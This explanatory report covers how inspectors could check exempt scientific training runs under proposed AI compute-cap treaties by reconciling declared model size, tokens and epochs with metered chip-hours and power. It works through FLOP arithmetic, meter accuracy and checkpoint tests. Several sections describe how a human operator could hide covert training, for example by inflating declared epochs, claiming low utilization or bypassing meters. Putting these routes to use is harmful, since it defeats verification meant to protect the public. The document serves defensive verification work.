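# Reconciling declared dataset size and model size with measured compute and energy use

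## What is compared, and why an exempt training run needs checking

Training an AI model means adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. The work is nearly all arithmetic, and large models need so much of it that only data centres full of specialised chips can finish in weeks or months. Inspectors can count arithmetic operations, so several proposals for halting the development of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems would forbid training runs above a certain number of operations and require inspections of data centres.

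A halt of this kind may still allow narrow scientific models, such as one that predicts how proteins fold. The operator, meaning the party that runs the chips, then has to declare the size of the model, the amount of training data, and the number of passes over that data. An inspector can use those figures to calculate how much computation the declared run should have taken, and compare the result with the chip time and electricity that meters recorded. If the recorded use is much higher than the declaration implies, something else may have run on the same machines.

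None of the proposed agreements is in force. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafted an early one, which would ban developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. Interest has since spread to the industry. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a summer 2026 open letter in which over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing development.

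### The ceilings and the exemption

All these drafts measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments could still restrain AI development if they wanted to, uses that text as its model. The treaty's rules for a training run depend on the run's size.

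| Training run | Rule in Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The operator's state reports the run beforehand, with code, data and a FLOP estimate; US and Chinese inspectors approve it in writing |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on an already trained model | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The top ceiling is low compared with the compute used to train recent models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

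Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a trained model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training, so they chose to count operations instead. A count of operations doesn't show what a model is for, so a large enough model of molecules would reach the same ceiling as a chatbot. The treaty's technical body may therefore authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general deems safe, unless the United States or China objects. An exemption may permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Another article encourages application-specific research, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling.

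The same chips can train a protein model or a language model, since both keep a chip busy with large matrix multiplications. Nothing in an Nvidia H100, the AI chip that Scher and colleagues use as their yardstick, limits it to one or the other. A hidden job can also be much smaller than the exempt one and still matter. If an operator has an exemption for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, one percent of that is 10²² FLOP, the size at which monitoring begins for everybody else. Ten percent is 10²³ FLOP, the most that the draft allows for further training of an existing model. Between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP already existed in mid-2025, many of them free to download, so an operator with a little spare capacity could start from one of those instead of training from scratch. The same spare capacity may also achieve more each year, because Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that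 the operations needed to reach a given level of ability have fallen about threefold annually. Their draft restricts research partly to stop that trend.

Other proposals have much higher compute limits. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an example cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, with registration of runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Narrow scientific models would probably never come near such a cap, so exempting them and checking the exemption matter mostly under a strict ceiling like Scher and colleagues'.

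### The units, in one example

Suppose an operator declares a protein model with 3 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a dataset of 200 billion tokens. A token is one unit of a sequence, such as a fragment of a word in text or an amino acid in a protein. (For images or weather maps, people count samples instead.) The operator also declares five epochs, or full passes over the dataset, so the model processes a trillion tokens in training. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the compute implied by the declaration, or implied compute, is 1.8 × 10²² FLOP.

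An H100 chip's peak rate for 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion operations per second; the peak differs for other number formats. In one chip-hour, meaning one chip in use for one hour, it can therefore perform at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations. At that rate, the declared run would take about 5,060 chip-hours. No real run achieves this, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Model utilization (MFU, for model FLOP utilization) is the share of the peak that goes into operations the model requires. At 40% MFU, the run takes about 12,640 chip-hours, or a little over eight days on 64 chips.

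A second measure, hardware utilization (HFU), is higher because it also counts repeated arithmetic. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and computes them again later. If the repeats add a third to the operations in the example, the chips perform 2.4 × 10²² operations in the same 12,640 chip-hours, and hardware utilization is 53%, compared with a model utilization of 40%.

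The number format matters just as much. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s at 50% utilization reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years, assuming 8-bit numbers. The chip's peak rate is half as high for 16-bit numbers, so both times would double.

The last quantity to compare is energy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a 10-megawatt facility with roughly 10,000 H100s, or about one kilowatt per chip, including its share of the building's power use. At that rate, the example run should use about 12,600 kilowatt-hours.

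The inspector now has three figures for the same work: the number of operations implied by the declaration, the chip-hours used and the energy used. The last two are metered, but the first depends on the operator's word. Scher and colleagues' draft would already require operators of large clusters to accept continuous verification of total chip use, which may include declarations of workloads, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work.

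Suppose the meters show 20,000 chip-hours instead of 12,640. At the same 40% utilization, the extra 7,360 amount to just over 10²² FLOP, enough for a second training run of the size at which monitoring starts. But if the protein model's training ran at 25% utilization, it accounts for all 20,000 chip-hours and there was no second run. Chip-hours alone can't distinguish these cases, because they measure how long the chips were in use, not how much arithmetic they did. Energy readings help somewhat, since a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one, but the relation between power and useful arithmetic is far from linear.

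### From a customer's bill to a balance sheet

This kind of bookkeeping is called compute accounting, though the term's meaning has shifted. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used it for the more modest task of estimating how much computation a customer had consumed on chips rented from a cloud company. At the time, a US executive order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The cloud company can multiply the number of rented chips by their peak rate, the hours and an assumed utilization, using figures that its billing department largely holds already. Alternatively, it can base the estimate on measurements from operation counters on the chips, traffic to memory and between machines, and power draw.

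Either estimate is an upper bound for any single job, because a customer can use the same chips for one large training run, several small ones, or serving a finished model to users, and the total is the same in each case. The estimates are also sensitive to their inputs. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. The same calculation gives about 38,000 H100s when it uses the 989 trillion operations per second in Scher and colleagues' definition.

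An upper bound on one customer's compute use is often enough for a reporting rule. A ban requires more, because the inspector also has to know how the rest of the compute was used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, focus on this remainder. In their approach, a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, other parties verify the registry, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Scher and Thiergart warn that this last step is not trivial.

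Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, worked it out as a balance with two sides. On one side stands the total computation at a site, estimated from outside the chips, for example with electricity meters. On the other stands the computation that verified declarations explain. Ideally the second adds up to 100% of the first. In their simplest version,

explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × MFU)

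which is the sum that gave 12,640 above. They say outright that they use the term differently from Heim and colleagues, whose aim was a single estimate. They also explain why chips are the thing to account for. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that nobody could be sure of having found them all.

The newest version, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), is meant for a slowdown instead of a halt. They want AI companies to log every workload in chip-hours and have the logs audited. They consider their baseline method too weak against an operator determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. That error would be tolerable for pacing an industry, but at a site with 10²⁴ FLOP of exempt work it amounts to 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the size at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring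 a run.

### Which way an operator would lie

A reporting threshold gives operators a reason to understate how much compute they use. Heim and colleagues worry that customers will split one training run across several cloud companies or accounts to keep the total in each below the threshold, much as people split bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. They propose monitoring the rate of computation as well as the total.

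An operator running a second, hidden job on exempt machines has the opposite problem. The meters have recorded the compute and energy used by both jobs, so the operator needs to declare enough innocent work to account for the total. This gives the operator a reason to declare too much, such as more epochs than the chips ran or a repeat of a run that happened once. Baker and colleagues call this inflated compute use. Their list of defences includes searching for near-duplicate declarations and checking the declared code for computations that contribute nothing to the result. They expect the code check to be the harder of the two. Inspectors used to tax or emissions reporting, where the usual concern is under-reporting, will need to look for over-reporting here.

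An operator can hide chip time by exaggerating inefficiency just as well as by exaggerating work. In the example, claiming 25% utilization instead of 40% hid 7,360 chip-hours without adding any operations to the declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore have the inspector assume a high utilization, close to the best achievable in practice. Honest operators whose software is merely slow then cannot account for all their chip time. This could hurt them badly, since under Scher and colleagues' draft, chips that inspectors cannot verify well enough must be switched off.

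The exemption puts some limit on how much an operator can exaggerate. If it covers a run of a stated size, declaring a larger run breaks its terms, regardless of the meter readings. This protects the inspector only if the stated size is close to what the run needs, and an operator planning a second job would ask for more than that.

### What lies outside the comparison

Inspectors can compare declared figures with measured ones only at sites that have meters, and a perfect match at a declared site is no evidence about undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues' draft requires every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, but somebody must find the clusters that operators fail to declare. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding them is the first part of enforcement to fail as the facilities that matter get smaller. Satellites reliably detect sites above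 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large facilities, had located the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Intelligence agencies can surely do better.

The comparison also cannot show what kind of data a model was trained on. A model with 3 billion parameters that makes five passes over 200 billion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²² FLOP whether the tokens are amino acids or English words. An operator could therefore declare proteins, train on text, and still make all three accounts match exactly. Heim and colleagues found that a cloud company cannot currently establish what data a customer trained on without direct access to the customer's code and data, and Baker and colleagues treat data checks as a separate task with its own methods. Scher and colleagues' draft would give inspectors access to the training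 data of every monitored run, at the facility or through an approved secure channel, with each access logged.

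## What must be declared and metered before the comparison starts

Before an inspector can compare a declaration with meter readings, both have to cover the same chips over the same dates. Otherwise, a gap between them may only mean that they cover different chips or dates.

### The boundary: chips, site and dates

An inspection starts with a list of every AI chip at the site, including spares and chips the operator describes as idle. A chip missing from the list could do work that is neither declared nor measured. The list must also give each chip's model, which determines its peak rate. Baker and colleagues would not simply accept the manufacturer's figure, since a manufacturer from the operator's own country might be colluding with the operator. The inspector could test the chips against known reference chips or, for more precision, remove a sample chip's layers and scan its circuits.

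The boundary for metering should depend on which machines can communicate, not on which building they are in, because chips in separate buildings can train one model if a fast enough network links them. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies already meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and those records can help to show whether outside machines took part in a job. A company can fairly easily spot a job spread across its own sites, but if the sites belong to different companies, each has records of only its own share. An exemption is therefore easier to check when it confines the declared work to one network run by one company.

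The metering period should run from the first test job until the exemption ends, with no gaps in the readings. If the inspector reads the meters only for the eight days that the protein model trains, the operator could train something else the day after.

### What the operator declares

A usable template exists, though its purpose was different. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches, or is going to reach, 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), list five things that a developer could provide at that point:

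1. Hardware allocation: the number and type of chips for each phase of training, and possibly the network between them.
2. Expected efficiency: the model utilization that the developer expects from small trials, and the number format.
3. Estimation method: how the developer calculated the total compute, with the model's architecture, the training recipe, the dataset size and the expected rate of hardware failures.
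4. Duration: the shortest and longest training times planned.
5. Timeline: the main milestones and the expected completion date.

Erben and colleagues would ask for all this between a few days and two weeks before training, when the configuration is final but the developer has not yet spent most of the compute. This timing also helps in checking an exemption, because the operator commits to a utilization figure before anyone has read a meter. In the earlier example, an operator who had forecast 40% utilization would struggle to explain 20,000 chip-hours afterwards by claiming 25%. After the run, the operator should add the measured utilization and actual duration, which Erben and colleagues include among the records to keep.

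An inspector who converts Nvidia A100 chip-hours into operations without knowing the number format could be wrong by a factor of 32. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the chip's published peak rates, which run from 19.5 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion with 8-bit integers.

The JRC list is too short for an exempt scientific model. Erben and colleagues count only the computation that shapes the final model's parameters, so they leave out failed experiments, data preparation and the training of helper models that generate data. Meters record all of that work, so the operator has to declare it too, with logs of the failed runs.

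The list also gives a dataset size but no number of epochs. That makes little difference for a language model that goes through most of its data about once. The protein model makes five passes, so an inspector who didn't know the number of epochs would underestimate its compute fivefold. The size of each sample also matters, because a million proteins may be short or long chains, and a weather map may have a coarse or fine grid. The operator should state the typical and largest size of a sample, and whether the software cuts or pads samples to a fixed length.

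Each job needs its own log entry, with the start and end times, the chips it ran on, the epochs completed and how it ended. Cloud companies' management software already tracks which customers use which machines. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes WattAMeter, an open-source tool that samples the power a machine's processors draw and can store the machine and job numbers with the readings. An inspector could then match each stretch of power use to a named job. Baker and colleagues add that operators may have to submit their code in two versions, one that is easy to review and one that runs at the original speed. The inspector would check that both give similar enough results.

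Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator compare two estimates of a training run's compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's size and data, and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. That may be acceptable for a reporting rule, but on an exempt run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the difference could be as large as the run itself. The developer also supplies the inputs to both estimates, and Erben and colleagues concede that the comparison would not detect fraud. Detecting fraud requires someone other than the operator to have access to the hardware.

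### Four sources of readings

| Reading | What it covers | Accuracy | Whom the inspector must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Type and number of chips, hours rented | Exact to the billing unit, which ranges from seconds to months | The cloud company |
| Counters and sensors on the chip | Each chip's operations and power, including its memory | About ±5% for power | The operator, the chip maker and the monitoring software |
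| Meter on a server's power distribution unit | Everything in the server, including ordinary processors (CPUs) | 1–5% for similar meters built into two supercomputers | Whoever makes, installs and guards the meter |
| One meter for the site | Everything, including cooling | Limited by uncertainty about the other equipment | The same people, and whoever checks for other power supplies |

Billing records are the easiest to obtain. Heim and colleagues judge them highly difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify, because the cloud company itself assigns the chips and counts the hours. But the records show hours rented, not hours used, and a customer who reserves chips for a month pays for them even when they are idle. The bigger problem is that many AI developers run their own data centres, so the firm using the chips also keeps the records and has a reason to falsify them. Heim and colleagues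 suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections for such cases.

Counters on the chip provide the most detail because they can record how many instructions the chip carried out. But the operator controls the chip, so Kimpson and colleagues point out that trustworthy readings would require tamper-resistant connections to the counters and verified monitoring software, neither of which exists yet. If the operator is honest, the counters can still be used to check and calibrate other meters.

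### How accurate the chips' own power readings are

Most published figures for AI energy use come from sensors on the chip's circuit board. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested these sensors on more than 70 Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip most AI developers use. For about 20 GPUs they had physical access to, they compared the sensor's readings with those from an external power meter placed between the power supply and the chip.

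Nvidia's documentation stated that power readings were accurate to ±5 watts. Yang and colleagues found that the error was instead proportional to the power, roughly ±5%, or about 35 watts on a chip drawing 700. They attribute it mainly to small variations in the resistors that the sensors use to measure current. Each card's readings had an almost perfectly linear relationship to the external meter's, so calibrating each card once would remove most of the error.

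A second error comes from gaps in sampling. On the A100, the sensor averages power over 25 milliseconds and then records nothing for the next 75, so it misses three quarters of the chip's activity. The H100 has the same gap in one of its reporting modes. When Yang and colleagues ran a test program that alternated between high and low power every 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the error in measured energy reached 30%. Adding short delays between repetitions brought it below 5%. On some cards, the averaging period also changed with Nvidia's driver software, from one second to a tenth of a second and back, so the inspector should record the driver version. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an open-source external meter, describes how researchers lengthened their test programs by several orders of magnitude to get enough readings from on-board sensors. A training run lasting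 days provides plenty of readings, and for most jobs the missed intervals should average out.

The ±5% error does not average out over time, but it may average out across chips. If the errors on the 64 chips in the example are independent, the error in their combined total should fall below 1%. Yang and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model or manufacturer, which supports that assumption, but they caution that independence is not guaranteed. If the errors were all in the same direction, the full 5% would remain. On an exempt run of 10²⁴ FLOP, that is enough to hide a job that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would monitor.

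Data-centre chips also have a counter that adds up energy continuously. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of the energy cost of a training method, calls this counter exact for its purpose and notes that most workstation and consumer cards lack it. Kimpson and colleagues found no published accuracy figure for the A100's counter and assumed ±5%, which Nvidia gives for the power readings of much older chips. Their assumption is safer until someone tests the counter against an external meter. The *Minibatch persistency* study follows a rule worth copying: it notes how the software obtained each energy figure and records a failed reading as missing, never as zero.

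### Meters outside the chip

A meter on the power feed does not depend on the operator's chips or software. Data centres distribute electricity to servers through power distribution units, and Baker and colleagues propose putting meters on these units to count chip-hours. According to *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025), some research systems already use units with built-in meters to track whole servers or clusters.

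Baker and colleagues give no accuracy figure for these meters, but figures exist for similar ones. Some supercomputers made by HPE measure power on each server's main board, outside the chips. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports that tests during product development found these readings accurate to within 5% on Frontier and 1% on Portage. The board readings are slightly higher than those from the chips' own sensors because they are taken before the last voltage conversion, which loses some energy. An inspector with both readings would expect a small, steady gap between them and could investigate if it changed.

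The further a meter is from the chips, the more other equipment it covers. Nvidia's on-board reading covers the chip and its memory, according to *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026). A server meter adds CPUs and network cards, and a site meter adds the cooling plant. The inspector has to estimate the extra consumption and subtract it, so any error in the estimate carries over into the figure for the AI chips.

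Suppose a 10-megawatt site holds 10,000 H100s that draw 700 watts each, leaving 3 megawatts for everything else. If the inspector overestimates that remainder by 10%, 300 kilowatts go unaccounted for, enough to run about 430 more chips at full power. In 30 days at 40% utilization, those chips could perform 4.4 × 10²³ operations, over four times what Scher and colleagues' draft allows for further training of an existing model.

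The estimates for the other equipment are less reliable than they appear. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites a 99% correlation between Intel's CPU power readings and measurements at the plug, but found no similar test for AMD's. Readings could correlate perfectly with plug measurements and still all be 20% too low. Idle power also varies. Kimpson and colleagues measured one idle A100 at between 63 watts when cold and 96 watts just after heavy work, and allowed for a range of 41 watts after adding the meter's tolerance. They do not subtract a standard idle figure, because the operator controls the fans, clock speeds and idle states. Energy per operation varies too, so estimating how many operations the remaining energy could have supported is a separate problem.

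Cost is the main argument against metering every server. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that external meters can be more accurate than on-board sensors but need dedicated equipment and do not scale easily to large clusters. The exemption reduces this problem because the inspector needs meters only on the exempt machines.

### Protecting the meters and finding other supplies

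An operator who cannot falsify a meter's readings may still open the meter, replace it or bypass it. Tamper-evident housings, such as sealed boxes that show damage when opened, leave a trace of this but do not prevent it. Baker and colleagues combine them with cameras and routine inspections of a random sample. Tamper-proof housings, which would prevent it, are much harder to make. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists robust protection against tampering as an open challenge, especially if the attacker is a state.

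Operators also fear that a foreign meter could contain a device for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, published design. The operator could scan the meters, take some apart and keep them off the internet. Inspectors would read the logs on site with the operator's staff present, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities.

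None of this helps if some of the chips' electricity bypasses the meters. Inspectors therefore have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing the metered power with the site's electrical equipment, cooling capacity and heat output. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site that gives off 12 megawatts of heat while its meters show 10 has an unmetered supply. This check is too coarse to detect unmetered power going to a few dozen chips.

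### What present equipment can do

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud billing records and coarse power monitoring are ready now. An inspector could therefore begin with job logs, billing records where an independent cloud company holds them, and sealed meters on the power distribution units. On-board readings would serve as a cross-check.

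Metering individual chips from outside is harder. Baker and colleagues expect it may require redesigned servers, with a measuring device between every chip and its power supply. Secure counting of operations inside the chip is further off, and Ansari places it in the research stage. The existing counters are a weak basis for it because they were designed for debugging and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. One alternative would spread 10,000 small security circuits across an H100, using less than 1% of its transistors. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips have them.

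## Counting the operations that declared parameters, tokens and epochs imply

The rule of thumb for implied compute is six operations per parameter per token, usually written C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. An inspector should know where the six comes from, because the formula is inaccurate for models that break the assumptions behind it.

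### Where the six comes from

Nearly all the parameters of a language model are weights in large matrices. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. With two operations per weight, a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token.

The training software then compares the model's prediction with the correct answer and works back through the layers. For every weight, it calculates how the weight's input affects the error, which it needs for the layer before, and how the weight itself affects the error, which it needs to adjust the weight. Each of these two calculations takes a multiplication and an addition, so this backward pass takes about 4N operations per token. The two passes together take about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for the whole run.

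The formula ignores some smaller steps, such as normalisation, which Erben and colleagues consider a very small part of the computation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models, puts the multiplier at 5 to 8 in practice. For the protein model in the earlier example, that is 1.5 × 10²² to 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. The multiplier is lower if the operator freezes part of the model, because a frozen parameter is not adjusted and so takes four operations instead of six. The formula also excludes the arithmetic that chips repeat to save memory, which increases a run of 10²⁵ FLOP by half in an example from Scher and Thiergart.

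The formula works for any kind of sequence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which developers have duties under the EU's AI Act. In one example, the guidelines apply the formula to a text model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, and get 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

*RITA* (2022) trained each model in a family of protein models on 150 billion amino acids, so the version with 1.2 billion parameters took about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. It used every sequence both forwards and backwards. An inspector would need to ask whether a declared token count covers both directions, since the compute doubles if it covers only one.

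The operation count for a genome model also depends on how many letters make up a token. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. If each letter is a token, one training pass over the genome takes 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a model with a billion parameters. If each token is six letters, the same pass takes a sixth of that.

Padding also adds to the operation count, because some software fills short sequences with blanks to bring them to a fixed length, and the chips do arithmetic on the blanks. Training for *recAMPLIFY* (2026), another family of protein models, avoids most of this by packing sequences of different lengths into blocks of 32,768 tokens.

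### Sparse models and long sequences

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks but uses only a few for each token, so Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. If the protein model had 3 billion parameters but used 1 billion per token, the implied compute would be 6 × 10²¹ FLOP instead of 1.8 × 10²². An operator who declared all 3 billion parameters would overstate the compute threefold.

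Long sequences have the opposite effect. Most sequence models compare each token with the others in its sequence, a step called attention. These comparisons involve no parameters, so 6ND leaves them out, and their cost per token grows with the length of the sequence. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that run language models, uses a formula with corrections for both sparse models and attention:

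operations per token = 6 × (active parameters − embedding parameters) + 12 × layers × width × sequence length

The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. Embedding parameters form a lookup table that turns tokens into those numbers, and a lookup takes almost no arithmetic. The table matters mostly in small text models. In experiments from *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), embeddings made up 53% of a model with 23 million other parameters, but 15% of one with 361 million other parameters. A protein model needs entries for only about twenty amino acids, so its table is tiny.

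Attention can be a much larger correction. Suppose the 3-billion-parameter protein model has 32 layers and a width of 2,800. The formula then gives:

| Sequence length | Extra operations for attention, relative to 6ND |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 3% |
| 8,000 tokens | 48% |
| 131,000 tokens | 780% |

The extra operations are about half as many if the model compares each token only with earlier ones and the software skips the other comparisons. Most proteins are a few hundred amino acids long, so 6ND is good enough for protein models. For a genome model that reads long stretches of DNA, it could be several times too low.

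Erben and colleagues tested the simple formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta. It gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation. Most of the training used sequences of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% used sequences of 131,000. But Llama has 135 times as many parameters as the protein model, and attention takes a smaller share of the computation in a wider model, so the close match is weak evidence about small scientific models. Both figures are calculations, and neither measures how many operations the chips performed.

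The Commission's guidelines appear to contain a mistake in their rule for when attention is negligible. Under the rule, a model is large enough for 6ND if its number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. The protein model would pass that test with sequences of a million tokens, for which attention would take about 60 times as many operations as everything else. The rule makes sense if it compares the input with the model's width instead. An inspector should ask for the number of layers, the width and the sequence lengths, and calculate the attention term directly. Even with that term added, 6ND fails for models that use the same parameters many times on one input, as many image models do.

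### Unique tokens and tokens processed

D counts each token again in every epoch, so it equals the number of unique tokens in the dataset times the number of epochs. The Commission gives the extreme example of a language model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs. One epoch takes 6 × 2.6 × 10⁹ × 61 × 10⁹, or about 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. All 164 take about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 1.5 × 10²³. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a run of one epoch would need no report, while the full run would need written approval from inspectors.

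Epochs are also the easiest of the declared figures to inflate. An inspector can count the parameters in the saved model and the tokens in the dataset, but the model file is the same size after five epochs as after eight. Each epoch of training the protein model takes 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 2,530 chip-hours at 40% utilization. An operator who ran five epochs and declared eight could attribute 1.1 × 10²² FLOP of other computation to the three extra epochs, slightly more than the size at which the draft treaty starts monitoring a run. A useful check therefore has to distinguish five epochs from eight.

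A high number of epochs is not suspicious in itself. *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy* (2026) estimates the compute behind earlier models of cell images, including one trained for 100 epochs and another for 200. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports 100-epoch experiments on models that predict the forces between atoms.

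### Whether more epochs would have helped

One possible check is whether a sensible developer would have run so many epochs. Repeating data eventually stops helping, because the model starts to memorise its examples and gets worse at predicting new ones. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) shows this for models with 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens of text, whose loss (prediction error) on new text fell over the first epochs and then rose.

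Chai and Xiong measured the decline in value more closely. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on web text for up to 16 epochs, and compared each with models of the same size trained on each token only once. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of the repeated tokens dropped to half after about four or five epochs for models that processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for those that processed 300. In a separate experiment with a billion unique tokens, loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters, and after about four for one with 2 billion.

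The protein model has far more data per parameter, so it could use more epochs. Chai and Xiong's formulas put the half-value point at about 14 epochs and the lowest loss at about 38. Both figures are extrapolated from text to proteins and lie well outside the tested range. If they are even roughly right, eight epochs would be as reasonable as five, and we can't use the check to distinguish between them.

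The Commission's example is an even bigger problem for this check. The same formula predicts that the model's loss would be lowest at around 22 epochs, but its developers ran 164. A limit high enough to let that model pass would also allow about 280 epochs for the protein model.

The useful number of epochs also depends on the training method. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, reduced the penalty for repeating data by about 70%. Developers can also vary the examples between epochs, for instance by rotating a molecule. In the experiments on forces between atoms, this made repeated data about as good as new data.

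Declared epochs may have been run even if they were pointless, because honest developers sometimes keep training after it has stopped helping. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) cites reports of diminishing returns in ESM-2, a family of protein models, between 270,000 and 500,000 training steps, which is nearly half the run. An inspector who treated those steps as fictitious would have accused the developers falsely.

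### The loss record and saved checkpoints

Training software normally logs the loss at every step, and each step processes one batch of examples. The number of steps should therefore equal the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) uses this relation to estimate the compute behind published models of brain scans. The study uses an official running count of operations where possible, then data stored in the saved model, then configuration files and code, and the written description only as a last resort. An inspector could use the same order. The arithmetic is exact, but the operator produces all of these records, so agreement between them shows only that they are consistent.

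An inspector could not reliably work out the number of epochs from a model's loss values. Repeating data usually opens a gap between the model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data, but Chai and Xiong found that the gap also depends on the order of the data. When they repeated each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of going through the whole dataset each time, the gap nearly disappeared, although the loss on new text rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. The gap also grew faster for computer code than for books.

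Copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints, are better evidence. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that operators keep them along with a transcript of the training. The operator would give the inspector a digital fingerprint of each item and later supply the originals on computers both sides trust. The inspector could then measure each checkpoint's loss and compare it with the log.

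*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adds a test of whether a checkpoint comes from the declared point in training. A model's memorization of examples is unusually strong for a while after it trains on them. The inspector measures memorization across different portions of the data and checks whether it is strongest for the portion declared to come just before the checkpoint. This pattern appeared in small language models and was clearer in one with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million. In a run whose data order differed from the declared one, the pattern did not match the declaration. The test needs only a small sample of the data, so it takes much less compute than repeating the training.

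The test also works on repeated data, at least for two epochs. If it also works for eight, it could expose an operator who declared eight epochs but ran only five, because that operator would have no genuine checkpoints from the last three. The inspector could then tell between which two checkpoints training stopped. With ten checkpoints per epoch, each interval of the protein model's training accounts for 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the size of job that the draft treaty would monitor. However, a checkpoint can pass even if the model trained on only some of the data in its interval, so the test can expose a missing epoch more easily than a shortened one. Nobody has yet published an error rate for the test on runs with many epochs.

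### Estimating compute from the finished model

A final approach starts from the finished model's performance. Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and data. The best known, the Chinchilla law, has the form

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the error that no model can avoid and the other constants come from fitting the formula to many small training runs. If the inspector measures the loss and counts the parameters, the only unknown is D, the number of tokens processed. A model that performs worse than the law predicts may have trained for fewer epochs than its operator declared.

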